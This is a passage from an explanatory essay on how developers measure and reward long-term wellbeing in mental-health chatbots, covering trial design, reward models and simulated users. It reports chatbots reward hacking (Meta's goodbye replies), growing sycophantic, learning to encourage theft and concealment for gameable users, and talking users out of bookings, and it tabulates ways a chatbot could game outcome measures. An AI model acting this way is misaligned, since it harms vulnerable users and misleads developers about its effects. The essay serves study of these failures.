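If 500 parents each have 20 such moments, the trial yields 10,000 ratings, 5,000 for each kind of reply. If the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 20, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 1.1 points. Randomising each parent only once would leave 250 ratings for each kind of reply, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. The exact gain depends on how similar each parent's ratings are to one another.

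This approach assumes that the effect appears before the next random choice and that people keep answering. The estimate is also an average over the conversations that the trial created. A developer who sees that asking what led up to the row helps on average, and then makes the chatbot always ask, may be disappointed, because people who welcome the question every other time may find it maddening every time.

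The trial would reveal very little about depression a month later. With 20 coin tosses each, about three-quarters of the parents would receive the question between 8 and 12 times. Nearly all parents would have had almost the same mixture of replies, so the mixture could explain little of the difference in their scores.

Researchers can study how the order of treatments matters by randomising people less often and waiting longer between choices. In a sequential multiple-assignment trial, they assign each person to a first treatment and may randomise again later, often depending on how the person is doing. MDedge's *Text vs Video Psychotherapy* reports a trial of this kind in 850 adults with depression, which found messaging therapy about as effective as video therapy. To test four sequences instead of a million, a chatbot developer could randomise people to receive comfort or questions for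 the first two weeks, then randomise those who had not improved to stay with that style or switch.

### Predicting the later outcome from early signs

Another way to avoid a long and expensive follow-up is to predict the delayed outcome from early ones. Economists have a method for this called a surrogate index. The developer first takes records of people who answered both early and late questions, and fits a formula that predicts the PHQ-9 score after three months from, say, mood after the chat, sleep that week and whether the person took a planned step. The developer then randomly assigns new users to one of two replies and asks them only the early questions. The formula turns their answers into a predicted PHQ-9 score for each person, and the difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated delayed effect.

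The estimate is right only if the early signs capture every way the reply affects the later outcome, and if they relate to that outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the old records. Hidden differences between people can also make the estimate wrong, because they may explain why the early signs predicted the outcome.

A correlation between an early sign and the later outcome does not guarantee any of this. Suppose a developer's only early sign is how calm mothers feel after the chat, from 0 to 10. In the old records, each extra point of calm goes with a PHQ-9 score 0.5 points lower a month later, mostly because mothers with smaller troubles are both calmer and less depressed. Each point of calm itself lowers the later score by only 0.2 points, while talking to the son within a week lowers it by 2 points.

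| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Average calm after the chat | 7 | 6 |
| Mothers who talk to their sons within a week | 30% | 50% |
| Average PHQ-9 predicted from calm | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Actual average PHQ-9 after a month | 11.0 | 10.8 |

A scores half a point higher on the index, but B is better by 0.2. The correlation was real, and calmer mothers may well do better than less calm ones within both groups. The index still ranks the two replies wrongly because A calms mothers without leading to the conversation at home, which would have made a larger difference. These numbers are invented, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery similarly raised ratings while reducing people's willingness to make up.

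Adding the talk with the son to the index would solve the problem in this example. It would not help if A also harmed the mother in a way nobody measured, such as by keeping her up until two in the morning discussing her grievances. A surrogate index is therefore more trustworthy when it includes the steps through which a reply is supposed to work, as well as how people felt about it.

Accurate predictions about individuals aren't enough either. According to *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes*, models using only early symptoms can predict who will benefit from online CBT with about 67% accuracy, which researchers have suggested is clinically useful. These predictions can help a clinic notice that a patient needs more help. But such a model may succeed mostly by recognising people who were always likely to recover, so its accuracy doesn't show whether reply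 A or B would help them.

A better test uses past experiments that measured both early and late outcomes. If a developer has run 20 randomised comparisons between versions of a chatbot, it can check whether the version that scored better on the index usually had better PHQ-9 scores months later. An index that passes this test may still be unreliable for replies unlike those in the experiments.

### When is it defensible to randomise?

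Chatbots' wording is already partly random, and companies routinely compare versions on live users, so choosing at random between two good replies need not expose anybody to more risk than ordinary use. Random choice is hard to defend when there is reason to think one reply is worse. The evidence on flattery may already be reason to think this of reply A, so a developer would do better to compare reply B with another careful reply, such as one that comforts the mother tonight and asks about the row tomorrow.

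It is defensible to randomise replies to people in distress when:

- clinicians consider both replies acceptable for that person and don't know which is better;
- the person agreed to take part beforehand, preferably when they were not upset;
- neither reply withholds a warning, a crisis line or any other help that the person needs;
- somebody independent watches the results and can stop the trial;
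- the trial is large enough, and its outcome close enough to the reply, to give a useful answer.

The last condition rules out most trials of the effect of one reply on later depression. A company that randomised a single reply among 2,000 distressed people and then compared their PHQ-9 scores would be experimenting on them with almost no chance of learning anything. A trial with the same 2,000 people could usefully measure mood after the chat, or compare two styles of reply over a month.

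If somebody may be about to attempt suicide, the chatbot should follow the best available protocol, and researchers should not randomize whether it asks about immediate danger or offers emergency help. They might still compare two wordings of the same offer if clinicians judge both to be safe. They could then measure whether the person called the crisis line, because a call would come soon enough after the reply to help show the wording's effect.

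### A version, a style or a reply

Attribution becomes much easier when the two groups receive different replies over a longer period. The next table uses the same formula, with a standard deviation of 5. The middle row assumes that a change in style affects ten replies in a month and that their effects add up.

| What differs between the groups | Assumed effect on the PHQ-9 | People per group who must answer | People per group to enrol if 30% answer |
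|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.05 points | 157,000 | 520,000 |
| One style of reply, for a month | 0.5 points | 1,570 | 5,200 |
| Having the chatbot at all | 2 points | 98 | 330 |

A company can most reliably attribute a later outcome to a policy, meaning a complete version of the chatbot. It can randomly assign users to the old or new version and survey them a month later, without needing to know which replies made the difference.

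A later outcome can also be traced to a chatbot's style if the versions being compared differ only in that style, but this is hard to arrange. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the warmer chatbots were also more sycophantic.

Researchers can estimate the average effect of a single reply on what happens within minutes or perhaps a day, but realistically not on depression a month later. No method can measure the effect in one person. There are exceptions when the chain of events is short and well documented. If a chatbot tells someone a dangerously wrong dose of a drug and they take it that night, investigators can trace the harm without a trial, much as they would after an accident. They can't do this for a gradual change in mood or in a marriage, because no such chain of events links it to a single reply.

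Developers can still use delayed outcomes without tracing them to individual replies. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) propose using plentiful short-term feedback to produce a small set of reasonable policies, and scarce long-term feedback to choose among them. They note that the policy with the best short-term results can be substantially worse in the long term. In a constructed example with 50 adjustable settings, short-term feedback had already fixed 49, and their approach needed about 98% less long-term data than learning all 50 from scratch.

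The saving depends on the short-term feedback being nearly right. If it favours flattery, all the candidate policies may flatter, and the follow-ups will only show which is least harmful. The long-term outcomes that Rastogi and colleagues mainly discuss, such as whether people renew a subscription, are also much easier to collect than depression scores. But the approach suits the evidence that a mental-health developer could gather. A few thousand follow-ups could show which of two chatbots leaves people less depressed, if the difference is half a point or more, but they would not be nearly enough to judge the mother's reply.

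## How are outcome measures turned into a reward?

Training requires a score for every reply a chatbot writes, and a few thousand questionnaires collected a month later can't provide enough scores. Developers have instead built rewards from users' reactions, preferences people state in surveys, and the feelings of simulated users. Users' reactions at least come from people who had the conversations, whereas a simulated user's feelings are one model's prediction of how a person might respond to another model.

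### Hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot using the heart emojis that users give its replies. A user can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one.

The team tested how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down each related to whether new users were still active in their second week, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on their first day. They chose hearts, which had the strongest positive link. This was a sensible check, but second-week use doesn't measure well-being, and people who sent hearts might have liked chatbots already and stayed anyway.

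Ordinary preference training compares two replies to the same message. Heart reactions don't provide that comparison, because each user sees one reply and either gives it a heart or doesn't, so Meta used a different kind of reward model.

1. The team labelled a million replies 1 if they had received a heart and 0 if they had not. Because hearts are so rare, the team over-sampled them until they made up 10% of the examples.
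2. They trained a model to read up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest message and the reply, and to predict the probability *p* of a heart. The penalty for a wrong prediction was −ln(*p*) if the reply had received a heart and −ln(1 − *p*) if it had not. For a reply with a heart, a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30 and a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69, so the model learns to give higher scores to replies like those that people loved.
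3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each of many new prompts. The team kept the one with the highest score and adjusted the chatbot towards it, with the usual penalty for drift.

The over-sampling inflates the predicted probabilities, but the third step uses them only to find the highest-scoring reply. A more serious problem is that a reply can get a 0 even when the user likes it. If the mother finds reply B useful, puts her phone down and goes to think about the row, B counts as a failure.

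Meta also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which it had trained on expert raters' comparisons. It kept their weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. It then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
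| 0 | about 1,000 | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, a clear effect. The evidence for the 9.7% rise in the middle row is weaker, since its 95% interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can send many hearts.

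The last column shows reward hacking. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes answered gibberish with a string of goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest that a future system could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two, since an unwanted goodbye isn't helpful.

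The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual rates of hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts. A reward model can rank such chatbots accurately and still contain errors that matter only once a chatbot learns to exploit them.

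For people in distress, the subtler changes matter more than the goodbyes. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, where a user said their day was going badly, a reply that ended with reassurance and a list of resources scored higher on the reward model than one that ended by asking what was on the person's mind. This reward would probably have discouraged reply B, which also asks a question.

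### Preferences from a survey

Hearts show what people like but not why. For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) instead asked people with experience of mental illness what they wanted from a therapist, and built separate rewards for different qualities.

1. The researchers surveyed 335 people who had had a mental disorder in the past two years. Participants rated the importance of empathy, active listening, trust, respect for their autonomy and support for changes they wanted to make. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7%.
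2. The researchers turned 150 of the completed surveys into personas, which are written profiles of a patient's background, diagnoses and preferences. They used 100 for training and kept 50 for testing.
3. They took 2,379 posts by people seeking help on Reddit and had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write five replies to each.
4. For each post, GPT-5 played 50 of the training personas and ranked the five replies on each quality. A reply earned 10, 5, 0, −5 or −10 points according to its rank. The replies with the highest and lowest totals became a pair.
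5. The researchers trained six reward models on these pairs, one for each quality in the survey and one for safety. The models picked the preferred reply in 81 to 93% of pairs set aside for checking.
6. They then trained Mistral with a form of direct preference optimisation.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the chatbot from pairs of replies without having it write new ones for a reward model to score. It treats the change in a reply's probability during training as that reply's score:

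implied score = β × ln(probability now / probability before training)

The constant β controls how far the chatbot may drift. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. Their implied scores are ln 2 and −ln 2, a gap of 1.39. The formula for ordinary preference training converts that gap into an 80% chance that people would choose the preferred reply. DPO adjusts the probabilities until such predictions fit the recorded preferences.

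With one quality, that is the whole method. To balance several, Beikzadeh and colleagues used the empathy pairs as the main data and let the other reward models shift the target. With two qualities, training aims for

gap in implied scores = *w*₁ × (lead on empathy) + *w*₂ × (lead on safety)

If both weights are 0.5, and reply A scores 2 points higher than reply B on empathy but 1 point lower on safety, the target is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the chatbot still learns to favour A. If A scores 3 points lower on safety, the target is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and the chatbot learns to favour B.

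The balance made a large difference. In contests among seven models, the version trained on empathy alone won 93.6% of comparisons on empathy but only 47.8% on safety. The version trained on both won 77.6% and 62.6%. When the researchers trained on all six qualities, the chatbot won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, but its safety score fell to 52.3%, not significantly above the untrained model's 46.8%. (These contests involved fewer models, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.)

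In the example, A was less safe than B but won because it was much more empathetic. The formula therefore doesn't prevent the model from gaining on patients' preferences by compromising safety, although Beikzadeh and colleagues write that including safety in the reward does. A developer who wants safety to be non-negotiable would have to discard unsafe replies before comparing the others.

The 335 participants also never ranked the replies. GPT-5 predicted what people like them would prefer, and later evaluated the trained chatbots by playing the other 50 personas. To check its evaluations, six licensed clinicians compared the six-quality version with the untrained one on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. Most preferred the trained version on every quality, so the improvement was not just in GPT-5's ratings. But the clinicians often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured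 with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference, which is barely above chance.

On overall preference, GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority in 70.3% of the cases where they had one. GPT-5 picked the trained version in all the cases with a majority, so the 70.3% is just how often the clinicians' majority preferred that version. It doesn't show that GPT-5 can stand in for clinicians, because a judge that always chose the trained version without reading anything would have scored the same.

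The researchers acknowledge that they measured the quality of immediate replies, not symptoms or progress in therapy. The survey brought the reward closer to what patients say they value, but the reward still doesn't measure how any patient fared.

### The feelings of simulated users

Simulated users let a developer observe thousands of whole conversations and their apparent results without putting anybody at risk. RLVER, a 2025 system, trained chatbots this way, with rewards based on the simulated users' emotions.

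Simulated users are easy to please, which weakens this approach. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Clients Stop Following* that simulated therapy clients often change from resistant to cooperative within a few turns, whatever the counsellor does. If a simulated mother cheers up whenever the chatbot says something kind, training will reward kind words even when they wouldn't help a real mother.

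Qin and colleagues therefore built more stubborn simulated clients. Each has a diagram, like those CBT therapists draw, linking the person's basic beliefs to their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. After each reply from the counsellor, the model playing the client checks whether the topic touches a sensitive belief and whether the counsellor's approach confirms what the client fears. If a simulated mother believes that everyone blames her, and the counsellor asks what she did to start the argument, she is likely to become defensive. Otherwise she usually cooperates.

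Their counsellor has two parts. One chooses among 15 strategies, such as setting an agenda, reassuring the client or confronting a contradiction, and the other writes a reply that follows the chosen strategy. Both first learned from 2,000 conversations written by GPT-5.4. The part that chooses strategies then trained on the reward

*R* = *R*(emotion) + *R*(stage)

*R*(emotion) rises as the simulated client's emotional state improves. A separate emotion classifier checks the improvement to make reward hacking harder. *R*(stage) is positive when the conversation moves to the next stage of a standard CBT session and negative when the counsellor departs from the current stage.

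This reward reflects the purpose of therapy better than a heart does, but both parts depend on assumptions. The stage reward counts keeping to the usual order as progress, but if a mother mentions halfway through a session that she is afraid of her husband, the counsellor needs to abandon the plan. The emotion reward depends on the simulated client's feelings being realistic. Four CBT experts reviewed 120 simulated conversations, and for the model that the team used in its experiments, they agreed with 81% of the simulator's predictions about how the client's emotions would change. That was before any training, which might exploit the simulator's mistakes.

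Practitioners also rated how well several trained chatbot counsellors handled resistance. They gave the highest marks to a version that used the trained strategy-chooser and left the writing to GPT-5.4. This combination averaged 4.31 out of 5 for the effectiveness of its strategies. An automated judge had scored GPT-5.4 alone higher than the combination on most measures. Qin and colleagues argue that GPT-5.4 earned those scores by avoiding difficult subjects, and that the practitioners' ratings contradict the automated ranking. They may be right about the avoidance, but the practitioners did not rate GPT-5.4 alone, so their ratings can't confirm or contradict that ranking. The researchers caution that none of these results is evidence of effectiveness with real clients.

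### Which reply earned the reward?

Suppose a simulated mother is much calmer after 15 replies. Some helped, some made no difference and one may have set her back. If the developer gives the whole conversation a single score, training makes all 15 replies more likely. According to *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), most training with simulated users works like this. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the chatbot holds several conversations from the same starting point and training favours every reply in the conversations that score above the group's average.

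MICA divides the credit more finely. After every reply, a judge model updates three numbers that describe what the simulated user still needs, roughly in the way of understanding, emotional validation and active help. The numbers *x*, *y* and *z* are zero when the user needs nothing more. The user's distance from that point is

distance = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

and the reward for a reply is the amount by which it shortens the distance:

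reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

If a reply moves the user from (6, 5, 4) to (4, 5, 4), the distance falls from √77 to √57, so the reward is 8.775 − 7.550 = 1.225. A reply that increases the distance gets a negative reward. The researchers also tried scoring each reply by the remaining distance, but this worked less well. A poor reply late in a successful conversation still scored well, and a good reply to somebody in great distress scored badly.

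The immediate reward can be misleading too, because a reply may help only later. MICA therefore also calculates a return, which adds up the rewards from this turn onwards and gives slightly less weight to each later one:

return = reward now + 0.95 × next reward + 0.95² × the one after + …

The figures below are invented. Reply A soothes the simulated mother immediately but does little else. Reply B's question upsets her slightly but leads to a useful conversation.

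| | Reward now | Next turn | Turn after that | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.225 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.41 |
| Reply B | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.19 |

Reply A has the higher immediate reward, but reply B has the higher return. MICA puts the two measures on a common scale and weights them equally. It runs four conversations from each starting point and compares a reply's return with the returns at the same turn in the other conversations, because returns vary systematically over a conversation. It compares the reply's immediate reward with the immediate rewards at every turn in all four conversations.

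This still only approximates what each reply contributed. By the tenth turn the four conversations have diverged, so the method compares replies made in different situations. A developer could rewind a simulated user and try another reply, which is impossible with a real person. But trying four replies at each of 15 turns would take 4¹⁵ conversations, or more than a billion.

Zhang and colleagues tested MICA on several open models. These are the results for the largest, Qwen3-32B:

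| Test | Before training | After GRPO | After MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA (long support conversations with a simulated user) | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |
| EmoBench (multiple-choice questions about emotions) | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| EQ-Bench (role-play and analysis) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 75.7 |

GRPO used the same rewards as MICA but added them up into one score per conversation. The 10.6-point gap between the two on EMPA is therefore good evidence that dividing the credit among replies helps a chatbot raise this kind of score. A third method, which gave each reply its own immediate reward but ignored later turns, scored 78.3.

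The team adapted its training environment from EMPA, which makes the large gain on EMPA much weaker evidence that the chatbot became better at supporting people. The scenarios were new, and different models played the user and the judge, but the training used the same three-part scale and the same kind of simulated user as the test. MICA gained only 1.7 points on the two tests that the team hadn't built into the training. Those tests also measure somewhat different skills, so smaller gains would be expected. Replacing the judge model during training changed the EMPA scores by no more than 2.7 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, though all the judges used the same criteria for what a distressed person needs.

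The researchers also varied how much weight a smaller model's training gave to the return. Test conversations averaged about 27 turns with no weight on the return and about 32 with all the weight on it. Zhang and colleagues consider the longer conversations desirable because good support often takes time. That is plausible, but the reward includes no penalty for taking up the user's time, and five more turns may not be an improvement for someone who already spends her evenings with a chatbot.

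### Can a reward model judge six sessions?

A judge has much more to consider in a course of therapy than in one conversation. A suggestion that is reasonable in the first session may be careless in the fifth, after the client has explained why it failed. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 reward models, including general language models acting as judges, handle this longer history.

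One test of a reward model used 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, each with six sessions, from textbooks, the American Psychological Association and a set of synthetic dialogues. At nearly 14,000 points in these cases, the model read the last few turns and summaries of the case so far, then had to pick the counsellor's original reply over one or four alternatives. Language models had written the alternatives to contain subtle versions of 21 faults that therapy clients complain about, such as not listening or leaving them with less hope.

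When the original reply was compared with one alternative, the best reward model chose the original 86.5% of the time. Three CBT practitioners judged a sample of 200 pairs and chose the original in 86%, 92% and 94% of them, so the model did about as well as the lowest-scoring practitioner. With four alternatives, the same model chose the original 67.0% of the time, and a different model had the top score of 73.4%.

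The drop is to be expected because picking one reply out of five is harder than picking one out of two, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a sign that pairwise tests overestimate reward models. A judge that is right in 86.5% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the correct reply above all four alternatives only 56% of the time (0.865⁴), so 67.0% is better than expected from the pairwise result. The lower figures are still the relevant ones for a method like Meta's, which trains on the highest-scoring of several replies. If the reward model picks a flawed reply in a quarter or a third of cases, the chatbot will learn from many flawed replies.

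The reward models were least accurate on the faults that most resemble bad outcomes. When comparing pairs of replies, six leading models averaged 85.8% accuracy on misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging the client, but 79.4% on negative effects of treatment, such as new problems or lost motivation. A language model had written the replies meant to reduce motivation, and no client had actually lost motivation.

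PRMB also treats the counsellor's reply as the right answer, though another reply may have been just as good. To show that PRMB predicts useful performance, the researchers had reward models choose among 16 new replies and measured how closely the chosen ones resembled the counsellor's in wording and meaning. The models' ranking on this measure correlated at 0.70 with their ranking on PRMB. This supports using PRMB to find reward models that favour what a counsellor would say, but it doesn't show whether clients would benefit.

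### Three ways to reward the long term

Anderson and colleagues propose three signals that a developer could use to train for long-term well-being, in order of increasing cost.

| Signal | What the developer scores | What the developer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Per-turn markers | Whether a single reply has qualities that psychologists link to well-being | Evidence that rewarding these qualities improves people's lives |
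| Predicted outcome | How each reply changes a model's forecast of how things will turn out | Past conversations with known outcomes |
| Comparison of whole trajectories | Which of two series of conversations ended with less regret or more clarity | Outcomes gathered over weeks or months |

Per-turn markers would suit the mother's case. Anderson and colleagues suggest rewarding replies that help people tolerate uncertainty, invite them to consider another person's point of view, and comfort them without endorsing their account. B would score well on these markers and A badly, and a developer could find this out immediately. But a chatbot trained on such markers might ask "How do you think he felt?" in every conversation, including those with people whose partners hit them. Someone would have to check the markers against later outcomes, and keep checking as the chatbot learned to produce them.

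Comparing whole trajectories avoids dividing the credit among individual replies, because the developer only asks which month went better. But training then reinforces every reply in the better month, including the bad ones. With real people, the developer would also need random assignment and many participants to make the comparison fair.

Predicting the outcome is a compromise between the two. Suppose a model forecasts at the start of a conversation that the mother's PHQ-9 score will fall by 1.5 points over the next month. After the chatbot's first reply the forecast is 1.2 points, and after the second it is 2.4. A month later, her score has fallen by 2.0. The developer can reward each change in the forecast and make a correction when the real result arrives:

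- first reply: 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3
- second reply: 2.4 − 1.2 = +1.2
- correction a month later: 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4

The total is 0.5, the real improvement of 2.0 minus the original forecast of 1.5, because the forecasts in between cancel out. Every conversation that begins with the same forecast loses the same 1.5, so the one with the best real outcome still earns the most. This technique, called potential-based reward shaping, dates from 1999. It gives the chatbot earlier feedback on which replies seemed to help.

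For the same reason, shaping can't help a developer choose the right goal. If the final measure is the mother's satisfaction, and flattery satisfies her most, shaping will help the chatbot learn flattery faster. As Anderson and colleagues say, somebody still has to specify the long-term objective beforehand.

The guarantee also depends on the correction at the end. A developer who doesn't want to wait a month could leave it out and reward only the changes in the forecast. The total reward would then be the last forecast minus the first, so the chatbot would learn to raise the forecast whether or not the mother got better. MICA's formula draws on reward shaping but similarly has no real outcome to correct the simulated user's distance, so the chatbot is trained only to reduce that distance.

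Using forecasts can also make a reply lose credit for something it didn't cause. If the mother mentions after the first reply that she has lost her job, the forecast will get worse, and that reply's reward will fall.

None of the systems described here was trained on how real patients were doing weeks later. A company could have built such a system without publishing it. But Anderson and colleagues observe that existing alignment work does not make long-term well-being a target of post-training, and they present all three signals as proposals.

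Meta's experience suggests one reason. It used second-week activity to choose hearts as its signal, then trained on the hearts rather than on the activity itself. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder for a reward model to predict from a reply. Depression scores would probably be even harder to predict, and Meta can't record them automatically as it does retention.

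## What goes wrong when a model is trained on these signals?

A company that collected depression scores after every conversation could still use them to train a worse chatbot. When the company only compares two versions, the questionnaire's errors mostly cancel out. For example, if people report feeling slightly better than they do after a warm goodbye, and both versions say goodbye equally warmly, the warmth doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The errors don't cancel out in training, where a reply can score highly either because it helped or because replies of that kind inflate the score.

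Random errors mainly exaggerate progress. If half of the variation in scores is luck, about half of the top-scoring reply's apparent lead is luck too, but the other half is real, so choosing that reply still helps. Consistent errors do more damage because a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of preference training. Suppose a chatbot has only two kinds of reply, flattering and frank, and each kind always earns the same reward. Their result then implies that

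odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^(*k* × flattery's lead in reward)

Here *k* is the pressure of training, which rises when the developer relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If 30% of replies flatter at first, and the reward model scores them one point higher than frank ones, the formula gives these figures:

| Pressure (*k*) | Replies that flatter |
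|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 90% |

The reward model has the same one-point bias in every row. The starting model also matters, because a chatbot that initially flattered in one reply in a thousand would flatter in only about 2% of replies at the highest pressure. Real replies vary in reward, so under heavy pressure a few flattering replies with very high scores can dominate even if flattery scores lower on average.

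### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Simulated users with problems such as gambling, smoking or violent urges wrote to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each message came with notes about the user, much like a chatbot's memory of earlier chats. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process.

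They called users gameable if a chatbot could win good ratings from them with harmful replies. The notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and did not reward harmful encouragement.

When every user was gameable, the chatbot's replies were almost all acceptable at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging theft, violence and drug use. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and suggested how to stop anyone noticing.

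The chatbot encouraged gameable users' harmful plans and gave the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. It also learned to do this when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one test, half the users were gameable, and their notes differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The chatbot picked up the harmful behaviour even faster in that test than with the original notes.

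The team tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but made the models look safer on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but borderline conversations that the filter let through could still teach the chatbot to encourage harm. In a separate test involving travel and restaurant bookings, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

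The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. It shows that a small minority may be enough to teach a chatbot to give bad advice, and that averages can hide this. When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

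### When the chatbot can't see who wants approval

Later work suggests that a chatbot targets susceptible users only if it can recognise them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, experimented with RLVER, which rewards a chatbot for improving simulated users' emotions. *RLVER* (2025) presents these emotion scores as a way to address reward hacking, because they are easier to interpret than a learned reward model's output. But 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the chatbot can't see which ones.

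Zhang and colleagues varied the share of validation-seeking users from zero to half. They then tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them written by people the forum had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Training without such users left it unchanged.

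People who were not at fault also received more endorsement, so the chatbot had become more willing to take anyone's side, but it distinguished between the two groups at least as well as before. Asking for honesty barely limited the increase in endorsement, which was 13 points for at-fault posters who made no request and 11 points for those who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong. The mother could therefore ask for an honest opinion and still get reply A, because other users had rewarded replies like it.

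When the researchers stated each user's goal in words during training, the chatbot again targeted particular users. It endorsed at least 96% of people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. A general assistant that remembers past conversations may therefore learn to do the same, while one that sees only a first message may flatter everybody a little more.

These experiments also used small models and simulated users. However, when Zhang and colleagues tested six publicly released models trained for empathy, five endorsed people more often than the models they were built from did, even though those people were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those models differ from their originals in other ways, so the mixture of users may not be the cause.

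### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new reward, a test that would have shown how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

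OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but they missed the problem because none of those required before release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. That response included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured what the update had been trained to increase.

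By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

That August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. The post did not describe the new measure. It said OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, but acknowledged that spending less time in ChatGPT often means ChatGPT worked.

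### How each outcome could be gamed

Thumbs-up ratings are easy to game, but a chatbot could also learn to raise every outcome measure covered so far without helping anyone. It would not need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before a good score.

| Measure used as the reward | How a chatbot could raise it without helping | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mood just after a chat | Soothe the user, or take her side, just before the survey | Observed with simulated emotions, predicted for real mood surveys |
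| Symptoms, from questionnaires or text | Steer the user away from disclosing them | Predicted |
| Advice followed | Recommend something trivial or already planned | Predicted |
| Relationship scores | Encourage apology, even to an abusive relative | Predicted |
| Clinicians' ratings | Imitate the style of replies that clinicians prefer | Observed |

**Mood.** Suppose a soothing reply raises the mother's mood by 10 points, but the benefit halves every hour. A useful suggestion raises it by 2 points for the whole day. If the survey arrives immediately, soothing earns five times the reward. If it arrives at a random moment in the next 24 hours, soothing earns an average of only 0.6 points and the suggestion earns 2. Random timing therefore helps, but the developer would have to hide the schedule from the chatbot. Even then, a chatbot could learn to soothe people constantly. In the month-long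 trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer replies made people feel slightly better after each chat but didn't improve their emotional health.

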